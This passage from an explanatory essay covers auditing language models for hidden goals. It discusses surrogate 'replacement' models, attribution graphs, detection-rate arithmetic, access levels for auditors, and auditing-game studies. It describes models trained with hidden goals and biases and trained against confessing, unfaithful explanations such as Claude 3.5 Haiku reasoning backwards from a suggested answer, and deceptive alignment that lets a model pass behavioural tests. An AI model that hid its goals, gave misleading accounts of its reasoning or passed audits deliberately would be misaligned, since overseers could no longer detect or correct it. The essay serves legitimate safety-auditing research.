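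The result suggests a way to search without first guessing the goal. An auditor could run many questions with and without conversation formatting and list the features that the formatting activates. Lindsey and colleagues propose inspecting such features to find a model's most ingrained characteristics. Many of these features would probably be harmless, such as those for politeness, and a loyalty that is active only in certain conversations might not appear on the list.

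### When the auditor finds nothing

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They warn that if the method found no problem in a model, this would justify only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a target has a hidden goal. If it does, her method has a chance s of finding it, and the method never raises a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the chance of a hidden goal is

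0.1 × (1 − s) / (0.1 × (1 − s) + 0.9)

The chance falls only from 10% to 7.7% if s is 25%, but to 1.1% if s is 90%. The share of prompts for which the method gives satisfying insight is not a detection rate, but a method that explains so few prompts could easily have a low one.

Searching more prompts would help if each search had an independent chance of success. Ten such searches, each with a 25% chance of finding the goal, would all miss it about 6% of the time. But the searches could all fail for the same reason, such as a transcoder that never learned a feature for the goal, and then running more of them would not help. To estimate s, the auditor has to try her method on models with known hidden goals.

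### Who can run the tests

The tests differ in how much access they require:

| Test on the target | What the auditor needs | Who has it for a closed commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| Send a prompt that should trigger the behaviour | The replies | Any customer |
| Remove part of a prompt and measure the change in confidence | Probabilities of possible answers | Customers, if the interface returns them |
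| Change a feature and measure the effect | Weights and activations, plus transcoders or bridges trained for the target | The developer, and auditors it admits |

Outsiders can therefore confirm some findings, such as those about long lists or a ban on punctuation, without the developer's cooperation. They can also test the whole product, including any instructions and filters the developer has added. Someone who edits activations usually works with the network alone and learns more about its mechanism, but may miss the effect of these additions. An auditor with secure access of the kind Brundage and colleagues recommend could both test the product and edit activations.

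All these tests begin with a finding from the surrogate. An auditor could avoid that step if the developer deployed the readable model, or if she studied the target directly.

### Deploying the readable model

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues against using a separate model to explain an opaque one. If the explanation matched everything the original computes, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation must be wrong about some inputs. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, people cannot tell whether a particular case is in the other 10%. They also have to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

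Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief. For data with a fixed set of meaningful inputs, she finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. A rule with three conditions, using only age and past crimes, predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If people mistype 1% of these entries, about 73% of questionnaires contain at least one error.

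Understanding how a model works can also help people make it more accurate. When Rudin's team worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team improved performance more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again.

Rudin's argument is strongest for decisions such as loans and bail. If an interpretable surrogate matches a risk score closely enough to support an audit, the auditor should ask why the organisation doesn't use the surrogate instead. Rudin says the reason is often commercial, because a company can charge for a secret formula but would struggle to charge for three simple rules. She sees policy as the only way around this obstacle.

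The argument applies less well to frontier language models. Even if a sparse model copied the dense model perfectly, it would be so much more expensive to run that a company could still need the dense model to serve its customers. A surrogate that covers only deception can't replace a general assistant either. Rudin's objection also concerns explanations that people accept as true of the deployed model. It has less force against an auditor who uses the surrogate to find leads and confirms each one on the deployed model.

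### Reading or questioning the target directly

An auditor who inspects the target's own activations doesn't have to show that another model shares its mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues say that once a researcher has a hypothesis, she can sometimes test it with simpler tools, such as a linear probe, which predicts from a model's activations whether a certain concept is present. They expect finding the right hypothesis to be harder, especially in more capable models, and they think their graphs help most with that task.

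Behavioural tests require even less access, since an auditor can run them on the target itself through an ordinary interface. Researchers compare the two approaches in auditing games, where an auditor has to discover a behaviour deliberately trained into a model. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that varied prompts worked best, and that tools which did well by themselves often failed to help their automated investigator. A tool can therefore reveal useful information that an auditor fails to use.

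Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Behaviours learned from synthetic documents were easier to find than those learned from demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made audits harder. This makes it risky to apply an average success rate to a new model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that a tool that helps in these games may not help with behaviours that arise naturally, because the games use behaviours implanted by narrow training.

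Behavioural tools may do well partly because many models reveal what they are doing. *How to train your model organism* (2026) gave an auditing agent a set of models with planted biases on clinical questions. The researchers measured how often each model's written reasoning openly used the bias when the model chose the biased answer. This rate correlated at 0.79 with the success of audits that relied on behaviour alone. An auditor should therefore expect more difficulty with a model that never mentions its bias.

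*Pando* (2026) studies this problem by controlling whether models give faithful explanations, misleading ones or none. When explanations were faithful, prompting matched or beat every method that used the model's internals. The paper also warns that a tool that uses internals can seem useful only because it leads the auditor to ask better questions. A fair test of what the internals add compares the tool with a purely behavioural method, using the same conversation and budget for both.

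A model can also give a false explanation without hiding anything. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. The graph showed that it had instead estimated the answer's rough size and worked out its last digit in parallel.

In another example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for a cosine it could not calculate, and the prompt suggested an answer. The graph showed the model working backwards from the suggestion to invent an intermediate step. The researchers confirmed this by changing the suggestion, after which the written reasoning consistently arrived at the new answer. On an easy square root, the model reached the correct result whatever the prompt suggested. An auditor could run this comparison through an ordinary interface, but she would first have to suspect that the suggestion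 was influencing the answer.

The most serious weakness of behavioural tests is that a model could pass them deliberately. Barez and colleagues say that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want during training while pursuing a different goal. Examining the target's activations could help in principle, but only if the auditor can recognise the goal in them, and no current method does this reliably.

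### What developers have used surrogates for

In March 2025, Anthropic published a study that used a surrogate to examine Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model it had released in October 2024. The researchers formed hypotheses from the surrogate, which they call a replacement model, and tested them on the released model. They present the results as evidence that certain mechanisms operate in certain contexts, and say that the gaps in their understanding are still too large to guarantee the alignment of powerful models.

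OpenAI's work on bridged sparse models is at an earlier stage, and using these models in safety cases is still a proposal. Neither team presents its surrogate as a reason to release a model.

Anthropic's claims about the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 also do not rest on a surrogate. A developer that wanted to cite a surrogate in a release decision would have to repeat the tests on the exact version it planned to release, because a finding confirmed on an earlier version may not hold after further training.
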